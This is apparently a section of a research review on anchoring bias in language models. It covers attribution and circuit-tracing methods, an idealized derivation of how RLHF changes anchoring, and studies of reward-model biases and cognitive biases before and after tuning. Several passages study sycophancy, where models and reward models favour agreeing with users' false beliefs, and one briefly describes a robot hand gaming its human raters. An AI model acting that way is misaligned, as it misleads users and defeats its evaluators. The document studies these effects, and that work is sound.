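The third theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging the model's output over every possible order. With n items this takes n! runs, which is 24 for four answer options and over 3.6 million for ten. A random sample can take far fewer runs, and 100 orders bring the typical error down to 0.05 or less. The theorem covers only this remedy, so training might still make a model less sensitive to order in a single run. Averaging over orders wouldn't remove an anchor, because the number appears in every version.

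Wu, Guo and Yiu also tested twelve models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, placing the anchor in each of eight sentence positions. A curve based on their theory explained 89 per cent of the variation in anchoring by position. The anchoring rates they list for individual models range from 38.4 per cent for Mistral-Large to 51.2 per cent for Llama 3 70B. Both models use causal masking, so the mask can't explain the difference. *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the preference for early items in a list depended heavily on the model.

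The effect size reported for the supporting experiment on people doesn't match its published data. Participants anchored more when the anchor came before the background information, with a reported effect size of 0.52, inside the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But the published averages (0.51 and 0.68) and standard deviations (0.20 and 0.23) give an effect size of about 0.79, well above that range.

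Causal masking lets an anchor at the start of the prompt influence the answer, but the size of the effect depends on learned weights, which training can change. In *Anchored Answers*, a study of GPT-2, Li and Gao (2024) use "anchored" to describe a fixed preference for option A in multiple-choice questions, with no number involved. On five sets of questions where A was never correct, GPT-2 Large chose it between 97.6 and 100 per cent of the time. Li and Gao traced the preference partly to specific entries in the model's late MLP layers, including one that promotes tokens such as "A" and "An". Changing these entries reduced the bias without changing the causal mask.

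### Measuring the anchor's contribution

Valencia-Clavijo measures the anchor's contribution with the Banzhaf value, which was originally a measure of voting power. It averages the difference one voter makes over every possible combination of the other voters. Here the voters are parts of the prompt, and the result of the vote is an answer's log-probability, the logarithm of its probability.

Suppose a prompt has only two parts, an anchor and a question, and the model gives the answer "45%" these log-probabilities:

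| | Without the anchor | With the anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the question | −6.0 | −5.0 | +1.0 |
| With the question | −4.0 | −2.5 | +1.5 |

The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average of the two differences, 1.25. Since e^1.25 is about 3.5, the anchor makes this answer about 3.5 times as probable on average.

Valencia-Clavijo's prompts had four parts: an opening scene, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. The three parts other than the anchor can be present or absent in eight combinations, so each value for the anchor averages eight differences, one per combination. Valencia-Clavijo averaged these values over all the candidate answers and compared the average for the high anchor with the average for the low one.

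In GPT-Neo 125M, estimates usually rose with the higher anchor, but the anchor's average contribution often fell. Falcon 1B also showed a mismatch, as its estimates rose substantially while the anchor's contribution rose in some cases and fell in others. In Gemma 2B and Phi-2, both measures mostly rose. Valencia-Clavijo combined the two measures into a sensitivity score, which ranged from 9.83 for Gemma 2B to −1.95 for GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo's score is negative because the anchor's contribution often fell, not because the model resisted the anchor.

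Such mismatches can arise because the model's estimate depends on the answers' relative probabilities, which the average contribution does not measure. If the high anchor added 1 to the log-probability of every answer, the average contribution would rise by 1, but the estimate would stay the same. If it raised the log-probabilities of high answers and lowered those of low answers equally, the estimate would rise, but the average contribution would stay at zero.

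The method also gives the model's responses to some very strange prompts as much weight as its response to the full prompt. For example, without the other three parts, a prompt with the high anchor consists only of "65." and "65?".

### Tracing the anchor through the network

Banzhaf values are calculated from a model's inputs and outputs alone. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, by Hillary Owusu, Sarah Wiegreffe and Naomi Feldman, looks for the internal connections that carry the anchor's effect. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in both base and Instruct versions, on 100 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset. Each question had nine possible answers, including the correct one and both anchors. Each prompt began with the slot machine sentence, and the control prompt replaced its number with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens.

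Their measure is

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor's option.

If m is 5 with the control prompt and 3 with the anchor, the anchor's option has gained 2 points relative to the correct one. In all four models, m fell on average with both low and high anchors. This measure can miss part of the effect, because an anchor may also raise the probability of other options near it. For the Llama Instruct model with high anchors, the change in m correlated only weakly (0.18) with the shift in the average estimate.

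The direct way to find the responsible connections is to replace one connection's signal with its value from the other prompt, run the model again and measure how m changes. There are too many connections to test one by one, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates the result. It multiplies the difference in the signal between the two prompts by the sensitivity of m to that signal. If the signal differs by 0.2 and m changes by 3 per unit of signal, the estimated effect is 0.6. The best version averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts.

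To check the ranking, the researchers ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked connections (the "circuit") unchanged, and replaced everything else with values from the anchored prompt. A recovery score of 0 means m is as low as with the anchor, and 1 means it is back at its control value. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while random connections scored about 0.25 to 0.33. Ranking whole components with the simplest method gave only 0.36 to 0.67, so the effect seems to depend more on particular connections than on a few "biased" components.

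The strongest connections were in the earlier layers in Llama and in the middle and later layers in Qwen, so the early-layer effect that Huang and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may be specific to the Llama family. Within each model, low and high anchors acted in almost the same layers. About two thirds of the top 5 per cent of connections were the same for both. Circuits found with low anchors also generally worked for high anchors, so a model seems to use much the same mechanism whether an anchor raises or lowers its answer.

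Part of that mechanism may be specific to multiple-choice questions. The anchor's number appears both in the slot machine sentence and among the options, so a model could favor that option just by matching repeated text. This matching isn't possible with an open question, because the number appears only once.

### Whether tuning moves the mechanism

Base and Instruct models also shared 64 to 66 per cent of their top connections, compared with 66 to 71 per cent shared between low and high anchors within one model. The important layers stayed broadly the same, but a small circuit from one version didn't always work in the other. The table gives recovery scores for the top 5 per cent of connections. A score above 1 means that m rose past its control value, which is also an error.

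| Model tested | Anchor | Its own circuit | Circuit from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | Low | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen base | High | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen Instruct | Low | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| Qwen Instruct | High | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama base | Low | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Llama base | High | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama Instruct | Low | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Llama Instruct | High | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The circuits transferred fairly well for high anchors and poorly for low ones, but larger circuits transferred well for both. Post-training therefore seems to keep the general pathway but change which of its connections matter most. It's harder to tell how much of the difference comes from tuning, because rankings based on 100 questions depend partly on chance. Comparing circuits from each half of the questions in a single model would show how much they vary without tuning.

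The circuit can also change without the bias weakening. In Qwen, the average shift toward the anchor grew after post-training, from 11 to 14 per cent of the range of options for low anchors and from 13 to 20 per cent for high ones. But the number of questions, out of 100, whose answers moved in the expected direction fell from 98 to 75 for low anchors and from 95 to 82 for high ones. In Llama, the average shift grew from 3.5 to 6.3 per cent for low anchors but fell from 4.2 to 2.3 per cent for high ones.

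These comparisons cover all of post-training at once, so they can't show which stage changed the connections. A repair that weakens a few connections in the base model might miss the ones that matter after tuning, so developers would need to test it again on the finished model.

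## What human-feedback training can be expected to do

Post-training changes the connections through which an anchor affects a model's answers, but whether the effect shrinks depends on what the training rewards. RLHF bases its rewards on people's comparisons of answers, which could plausibly weaken anchoring, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

Human-feedback training may reduce anchoring because anchored answers are often wrong, and people mark wrong answers down. Suppose the slot machine stops on 64 and the model gives two answers for Gandhi's age at death, 70 and 78. A rater who knows the age, or looks it up, will pick 78. After many such comparisons, the reward model should give accurate answers higher scores whatever number comes before the question.

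Raters can sometimes recognize a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) count it as an advantage of the method that people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. Someone with no idea how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter can still reject 514 centimeters, especially if the prompt mentions that the user's phone has 514 notifications. If the reward model learns from such cases that unrelated numbers make poor answers, training could also reduce anchoring on prompts that no rater saw.

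### What a rater can't see

The main objection to expecting human feedback to reduce anchoring bias is that the bias is a difference between answers to two prompts, and a rater sees only one of them. If a model estimates 80 bridges after an anchor of 120, the rater can't tell whether it would have estimated 60 or 80 without the anchor. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem in robotics, where people judged from flat images whether a robotic hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it.

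Rewarding accuracy only partly discourages anchoring, because an anchor sometimes moves an answer closer to the truth. A well-informed rater will prefer the anchored answer in those cases, and will penalize anchoring only when it moves the answer further from the truth.

Models also tend to anchor when they are unsure, often on obscure questions that raters can't answer either. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with the source text and unlimited time. Both answers in a comparison may also be anchored, since they often come from the same model, so a rater may have to choose between 85 and 90 bridges without the option of choosing 60.

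Human raters also read the anchor, so it may influence which answers they prefer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that anchoring and other biases in people's comparisons become part of the reward model, and they propose giving suspect comparisons less weight. Their experiments used artificially biased labels, so they don't show how often real raters are anchored. A number mentioned in passing has little effect on people's own estimates, so most raters would probably ignore a number from a slot machine. They are more likely to be influenced by a figure the user suggests, and they may also prefer answers that agree with the user.

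### What the reward would have to do

A standard result makes this disagreement more precise. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the model that would best satisfy the RLHF objective if training worked perfectly. For a prompt x and an answer y, its probabilities are

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × e^(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model, and r and β are again the reward and the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that earns more reward gains probability, and it gains more when β is small.

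The next step is this report's own derivation, and it describes that idealized optimum, not a model that anyone has trained. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, a high one and a low one. The log-odds of the high answer are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the low answer. Taking this ratio cancels Z(x), which leaves

log-odds after training = log-odds before + D ÷ β,

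where D is the reward for the high answer minus the reward for the low answer. This holds separately for the control prompt and the anchored prompt. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

gap after training = gap before + (D with the anchor − D without it) ÷ β,

where the gap is the difference in log-odds between the two prompts. The gap changes only if adding the anchor changes how much better the reward model scores one answer than the other.

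Suppose the starting model gives the high answer with probability 0.30 under the control prompt and 0.60 with a high anchor. The log-odds are −0.85 and 0.41, so the gap is 1.25. The table shows what different rewards would do.

| D without the anchor | D with the anchor | High answer, control | High answer, anchored | Visible shift, in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0 | 30.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 | 1.25 |
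| −2β | −2β | 5.5% | 16.9% | 11.4 | 1.25 |
| 0 | +β | 30.0% | 80.3% | 50.3 | 2.25 |
| −2β | −β | 5.5% | 35.6% | 30.1 | 2.25 |
| 0 | −1.25β | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the reward model disfavors the high answer equally under both prompts. The gap is still 1.25, but the visible shift falls from 30 to about 11 percentage points because the high answer is now unlikely under either prompt, and the same gap produces a smaller difference in probability. This could be mistaken for a large reduction in anchoring. If a model instead started with the probabilities in the second row and the reward favored the high answer by 2β under both prompts, the visible shift would grow from about 11 points to 30.

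The fourth row could mislead a researcher in a different way. The reward model in this row has some anchoring, and training increases the log-odds gap by 1, but the visible shift stays at about 30 percentage points. A researcher who reported only percentage points would conclude that training had no effect.

A reward model with no anchoring bias leaves the gap unchanged. To close the gap, as in the last row, the reward model would have to penalize the high answer more when the high anchor is present, by just enough to offset the starting model's bias. Raters who see one prompt at a time have no obvious reason to rate answers this way.

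The visible shift usually matters more to users than the log-odds, though. If the low answer is correct and the reward favors it by 6β, the visible shift falls to about a quarter of a percentage point, even though the log-odds gap is still 1.25. So RLHF can be expected to help on questions where raters can recognize the better answer. When they can't, D is likely to be near zero, which leaves the original shift in place.

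The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on questions that raters can judge might teach it to ignore irrelevant numbers in general, including on questions they can't judge. Real training also stops well short of the optimum. And because the model's answers are whole texts, a rater can mark down one that openly bases its estimate on a number from a slot machine, even without knowing the right answer.

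### How much of the prompt the reward model uses

If a reward model ignored the prompt completely, adding an anchor couldn't change its scores, and the log-odds gap would not change. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in the Context* that a typical reward model is closer to this extreme than its designers would want. They trained one from Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and measured its attention. Depending on the layer, only about 5 to 22 per cent went to the prompt, while 60 to 89 per cent went to the markers that open the text and separate the prompt from the response.

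Those figures may exaggerate the neglect, because the marker after the prompt can attend to the prompt and may pass information from it to the final score. In a second, more convincing test, Dou and colleagues removed more and more of the prompt, starting from the beginning, and checked how often the reward model still scored the preferred response higher. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Share of the prompt removed | Accuracy |
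|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The reward model seems to judge mostly from the response. But Dou and colleagues also found that the relevant part of the prompt tends to come near the end, where the latest question appears in a long conversation, so removing the first 90 per cent of the prompt may often leave that question in place. In a few cases, they edited the prompt by hand so that a good response no longer suited it, and the response still received a fairly high reward.

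A reward model that is inattentive to context neither worsens nor reduces anchoring. It does more harm when the language model neglects useful text, because a response that ignores a retrieved passage can receive as high a reward as one that uses it. Training then does little to teach the model to use the passage.

The preference data may be part of the cause. In *DARM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that reward models learn to ignore the prompt by training on comparisons in which response quality hardly depends on it, such as a fluent response against a garbled one. In *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to causal masking, which reward models usually share with the language models they score.

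Dou and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having another language model mark the relevant parts of each prompt, then training the reward model to attend to them more strongly and evenly. Average accuracy on four sets of unfamiliar comparisons rose from 58.8 to 60.7 per cent. The gain is modest, and all the experiments used the same 8B base model. Attending more to the prompt also doesn't necessarily protect a reward model against anchors, because an irrelevant number in the prompt then has more opportunity to influence it.

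### Biases in the reward itself

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the top-ranked model on a standard benchmark, and found several biases in all of them.

One test of length bias in reward models used school math problems and compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model built on DeBERTa favored padding. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a padded correct one.

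The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6 per cent on average. This could matter for anchoring, because admitting uncertainty is often the best response to an obscure question. A reward that discourages hedging pushes the model to give a number instead, and the anchor may be the only number available.

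Moving the correct option among A, B, C and D also changed the results by 2 to 28 per cent, depending on the reward model, so training on reward models' scores could pass on a preference for certain letters.

The test of agreement comes closest to measuring the D term in the derivation above. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion from the user and checked whether the suggested answer now scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would follow none of the wrong suggestions and all of the right ones.

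| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

When a suggestion in the prompt makes a wrong answer score highest instead of the correct one, it has reversed the sign of the reward difference between them. In the idealized model, training on such a reward would widen the log-odds gap between the two answers. The AllenAI model is the clearest case, since it followed nearly every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones.

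Some of these changes probably reflect instability rather than agreement with the user. The reward models had scored the correct answer highest on every question that Fein and colleagues kept, so changing the prompt could lower their accuracy but not raise it. Even when the user suggested the correct answer, DeBERTa scored it highest only 60 per cent of the time. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how much change to expect from any edit. A user's suggestion can also carry evidence, although these reward models had already scored the correct answer highest without it.

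Neither Fein and colleagues nor Dou and colleagues tested numerical anchors. Such a test would need only four scores from the reward model. It would score two fixed estimates, one high and one low, after the control prompt and again after the slot machine sentence. Those scores would give D with and without the anchor.

### A repair that works for some biases

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model calculates its score from the last token's final state, which is a list of numbers. To find the part that represents hedging, they took the average state for hedged answers and subtracted the average state for the same answers without hedging. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then removed that direction from every state h before calculating the score:

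h − (p · h) × p,

where p · h measures how far h extends along p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected state is (0, 4). Whatever the first number contributed to the score has gone, and the second is untouched.

The repair reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and it clearly reduced position bias in three of the five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, fell slightly, from 70.1 per cent before the repair to 69.3 per cent with all the corrections combined. When the reward models had to pick the best of 64 answers to each math problem, the length correction raised accuracy slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

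When applied to agreement, the correction could not make the reward models follow fewer wrong suggestions without also making them follow fewer right ones or causing some other loss. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals inside the reward model. Numerical anchors might present the same difficulty, since a good answer often depends on a number in the prompt.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

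Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user's views even when they are wrong. The best-known attempt to trace it to human preferences is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF preference dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, then fitted a statistical model to predict which one people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

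"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. That may partly reflect a preference for detail, because corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response. But on the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic response scored higher than the explained correction 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

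This was a severe test because Sharma and colleagues had selected each sycophantic response as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The crowd-workers weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so their mistakes suggest that raters can believe a convincing falsehood, which is a different problem from liking to be agreed with.

Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong or the matter was disputed. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each response was in three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The table gives the corresponding difference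 for each dataset and for some kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable, because it occurs when the user is right. Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception, because its largest difference is on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Its raters are users voting on responses to their own prompts, whereas Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values. The choice of raters and instructions may matter as much as any general human liking for agreement.

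Human-feedback training could teach a model to agree with users even when the preferences it learns from are reasonable. If most users in the data are right, a reward model can predict people's choices fairly well by rewarding agreement, whether or not the user's claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting.

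### When training amplifies the preference

Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that base models are sycophantic too, and that it was unclear how much RLHF contributes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it should make things worse. They start from the same idealized optimum as the derivation above, though their β is the inverse of the one used here. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model's responses either agree with it or correct it. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by

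(average of e^(r ÷ β) over agreeing responses) ÷ (average of e^(r ÷ β) over correcting responses).

Agreement becomes more common if this ratio is above 1. When β is large, so that training changes the model only a little, the kind of response with the higher average reward nearly always becomes more common. The change is also larger if the model was more undecided before training. If agreeing responses receive 0.2β more reward than corrections, a model that agreed 30 per cent of the time will agree about 34 per cent of the time after training, but one that agreed 1 per cent of the time will hardly change.

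With a smaller β, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction earns 0, while 95 per cent of agreeing responses earn −1 and the other 5 per cent earn 5. Agreement then has the lower average score, −0.7. If the model agreed 30 per cent of the time before training, a β of 10 lowers that to 29 per cent, but a β of 1 raises it to 77 per cent. Training with a small β can therefore make a model more sycophantic even when the reward model scores correction higher on average.

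Shapira and colleagues trace the average reward to the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, which isn't the same as how often agreement wins. If raters prefer agreement to correction by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons but prefer correction by 99 to 1 in a tenth, the average log-odds are −0.28 and the reward favors correction. They also conjecture that the bias toward agreement is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because that person may believe the mistake in it.

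To see how often real reward models favor agreement, they took questions with a false suggestion from the user and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and correction did on the rest. Unlike Fein and colleagues, they compared responses only under the prompt with the suggestion, so the reward model may have scored the false answer higher on some of those questions even without the suggestion.

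They then tested whether these differences predict behavior by using the reward model to select the best of N responses from an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. The same reward model can thus increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the prompt, which may be why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimized against the Claude 2 reward model.

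## Comparisons of models before and after tuning

Training on human feedback could weaken or strengthen anchoring, so researchers need to compare models before and after tuning. Two early studies did this for cognitive biases other than anchoring, and their results seem to contradict each other. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) found that late versions of GPT-3 made errors typical of human intuition and that ChatGPT made far fewer. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) found stronger biases in tuned models than in their base models.

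### Trick questions and ChatGPT

Hagendorff and colleagues gave ten OpenAI models 150 puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The obvious answer is 30 days, but the correct one is 59. People answered the same kinds of puzzle for comparison.

| | Correct | Obvious but wrong |
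|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The oldest and smallest models rarely gave the obvious but wrong answer because they rarely understood the puzzles. GPT-1, for example, answered one puzzle with "a lot". The obvious answer made up less than 5 per cent of these models' replies, compared with 21 per cent for a mid-sized GPT-3 and 70 to 90 per cent for the largest versions. A low rate of human-like errors in a weak model is therefore not evidence of good judgment.

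The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, but this explains little of their improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer and no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not reliably change, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95 to 88 per cent.

Familiarity with the puzzles may explain more. They follow a few templates, and davinci-003's accuracy on the type with the bats rose from 12 to 92 per cent after it saw seven solved examples. ChatGPT may have met many such puzzles in training. This explanation works less well for another test, whose fifty questions each contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses (instead of Noah) took on the Ark. These questions vary much more, yet accuracy rose from 18 per cent for davinci-003 to 74 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 88 for ChatGPT-4.

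Hagendorff and colleagues mention RLHF as a possible cause of the drop in errors from davinci-003 to ChatGPT, but they also note that OpenAI had used it since davinci-002. If so, davinci-003 gave the obvious wrong answer 80 per cent of the time even after RLHF. OpenAI changed the procedure for ChatGPT by having trainers write both sides of a conversation, and it disclosed little about any other changes. The drop therefore can't show the effect of adding RLHF to a model trained without it.

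### Biases that grew with tuning

Itzhak and colleagues compared three base models with tuned versions on three biases known from research on people.

- The decoy effect: one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Some prompts add a third phone, the decoy, which costs $438 and also has a rating of 60. The decoy is a worse deal than the $350 phone, but its presence makes people more likely to choose the $350 phone.
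- The certainty effect: the choice is between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The other version multiplies both chances by four, which makes the $3,000 certain. The $4,000 option has the higher average payoff in both versions, but many people switch to the certain $3,000.
- Belief bias: people judge whether an argument is logically valid partly by whether they believe its conclusion. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but many people accept it because the conclusion is true.

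For each bias, the score is

share of answers choosing the target option in the version that should trigger the bias − share choosing it in the control version.

If a model chooses the $3,000 option in 90 per cent of the prompts where that option is certain and in 70 per cent of the control prompts, its score is 0.20. A score of 0 means no difference, and a negative score means the model's choices shift in the opposite direction from people's choices.

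| Model | Decoy favoring the expensive option | Decoy favoring the cheaper option | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
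| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scores higher than its base model on certainty and belief, although the differences between T5 and Flan-T5 on certainty and between davinci and davinci-002 on valid arguments are not statistically significant. The decoy results are mixed. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 because it chose the expensive option almost every time even without a decoy, so adding a still more expensive option could only draw choices away from the one it already preferred.

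The base GPT-3's scores are close to what a model would get by ignoring the content of the question. Itzhak and colleagues report that it nearly always chose the last option in the decoy test. Since they rotated the order of the options, a model that always chose the last one would pick the target in half of the control prompts, which have two options, and in a third of the decoy prompts, which have three. Its score would be 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17, and the actual scores were −0.15 and −0.17. On the certainty test, where both versions have two options, always choosing the last one gives a score of 0. The rise from 0.00 to 0.24 may therefore show that davinci-002's choices had begun to depend on the content of the options, and not that an earlier ability to choose without bias was lost.

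### Was the comparison fair?

Itzhak and colleagues scored base and tuned models differently. For tuned models, they read the choice from the written answer. Base models often replied with further questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. To correct for answers that a model favors regardless of the question, they divided each answer's probability after the full prompt by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. For example, if "Option 2" has a probability of 0.4 after the prompt and 0.2 after "Answer:", and "Option 1" has 0.3 and 0.1, the ratios are 2 and 3. The method then records Option 1, even though the model was more likely to write Option 2.

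This correction could hide or create a bias in the base models. In small-scale tests, Itzhak and colleagues also applied it to the tuned models and got similar results, so the correction is less likely to be the cause of the gap. They still list the difference in scoring as a limitation.

A more serious objection is that a model near chance can't show belief bias. The belief score compares accuracy on arguments about real things, where the believable answer is also the logical one, with accuracy on arguments about invented things such as "zint" and "thade". A model that guesses, always answers "valid" or reasons perfectly scores 0, because it is equally accurate on both. In the GPT-3 series, accuracy and bias rose together, as expected if this objection is right. GPT-4 was more accurate than any of them, at 84 per cent, but had lower belief scores than davinci-003.

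The belief score also doesn't cleanly separate bias from familiarity. A model might reason better about diamonds than about zints, which would raise its score even if the believability of the conclusion had no effect on its answers. Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions would be a better test, since belief bias should lower accuracy on them and familiarity should raise it.

Base models might have scored low because they didn't understand the task, so Itzhak and colleagues added examples to the prompt that showed the format without suggesting a biased answer, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. The base models' scores stayed low, except that Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 of Mistral Instruct without examples. Mistral's base model therefore already had the bias, which the prompt without examples had not revealed. Mistral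 Instruct's certainty score also rose with examples, so tuning may still have added something. Confusion about the format is now a less likely explanation for the other base models' low scores, but those models may still have been unable to solve the questions.

Very little of this evidence concerns human feedback, since Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct had only instruction tuning. The evidence for an effect of RLHF comes from comparing davinci-002 with davinci-003. The certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67 between the two models, and the belief scores rose by 0.02 and 0.10. Itzhak and colleagues treat davinci-002 as a model without RLHF, but Hagendorff and colleagues say OpenAI was already using RLHF by then. OpenAI did not publish the full training details of either model, and Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether RLHF alone caused the increase.

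### How both results can be right

Both studies found strong bias in davinci-003 and weaker human-like effects in less capable models. They seem to conflict because Hagendorff and colleagues emphasize the change from davinci-003 to later models, while Itzhak and colleagues emphasize the change from earlier models to davinci-003. Itzhak and colleagues also tested GPT-4, with one example in the prompt, and found lower scores than for davinci-003 on certainty (0.20 against 0.43) and on both kinds of belief bias. The main exception was the decoy favoring the expensive option, where GPT-4 scored 0.38 and davinci-003 scored 0.00.

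The type of task probably also matters. The bat puzzle has a correct answer, so any training that rewards correct answers should reduce the error. A choice between two phones has no correct answer, so a rater who sees only one version of the question has no reason to mark down either phone. A rater who likes guaranteed winnings may even reward a model for choosing them. Belief bias questions have correct answers, and GPT-4 improved on them. The explanation doesn't fit all the results, because GPT-4's certainty score was also lower than davinci-003's, and that test has no agreed answer.

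Tuning could reduce or increase anchoring. A question about Gandhi's age at death has a correct answer that training can reward. But when neither the model nor the rater knows the answer, an estimation question is more like the choice of phone, where training has no correct answer to reward.

### The same anchors before and after tuning

Owusu and Feldman tested anchoring in three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: the base model, the Instruct model and the model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The distilled Qwen model started from a base model specialized in mathematics rather than from the ordinary Qwen base model.

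The test used 50 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset, each with a control prompt and two versions that began with the slot machine sentence. Owusu and Feldman didn't ask the models to write an answer. They calculated how probable each model found nine candidate answers, and measured how far the anchor changed those probabilities using the total variation distance:

½ × the sum, over all candidates, of |probability with the anchor − probability without it|.

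Suppose a model has only three candidates for Gandhi's age and the high anchor is 79.

| Answer | Control prompt | With the anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 76 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 79 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The differences add up to 0.40, so the distance is 0.20, meaning that a fifth of the probability has moved to a different answer. The distance does not depend on the direction of the move. It would be the same if all of the 0.20 had instead moved from 79 to 70, away from the anchor.

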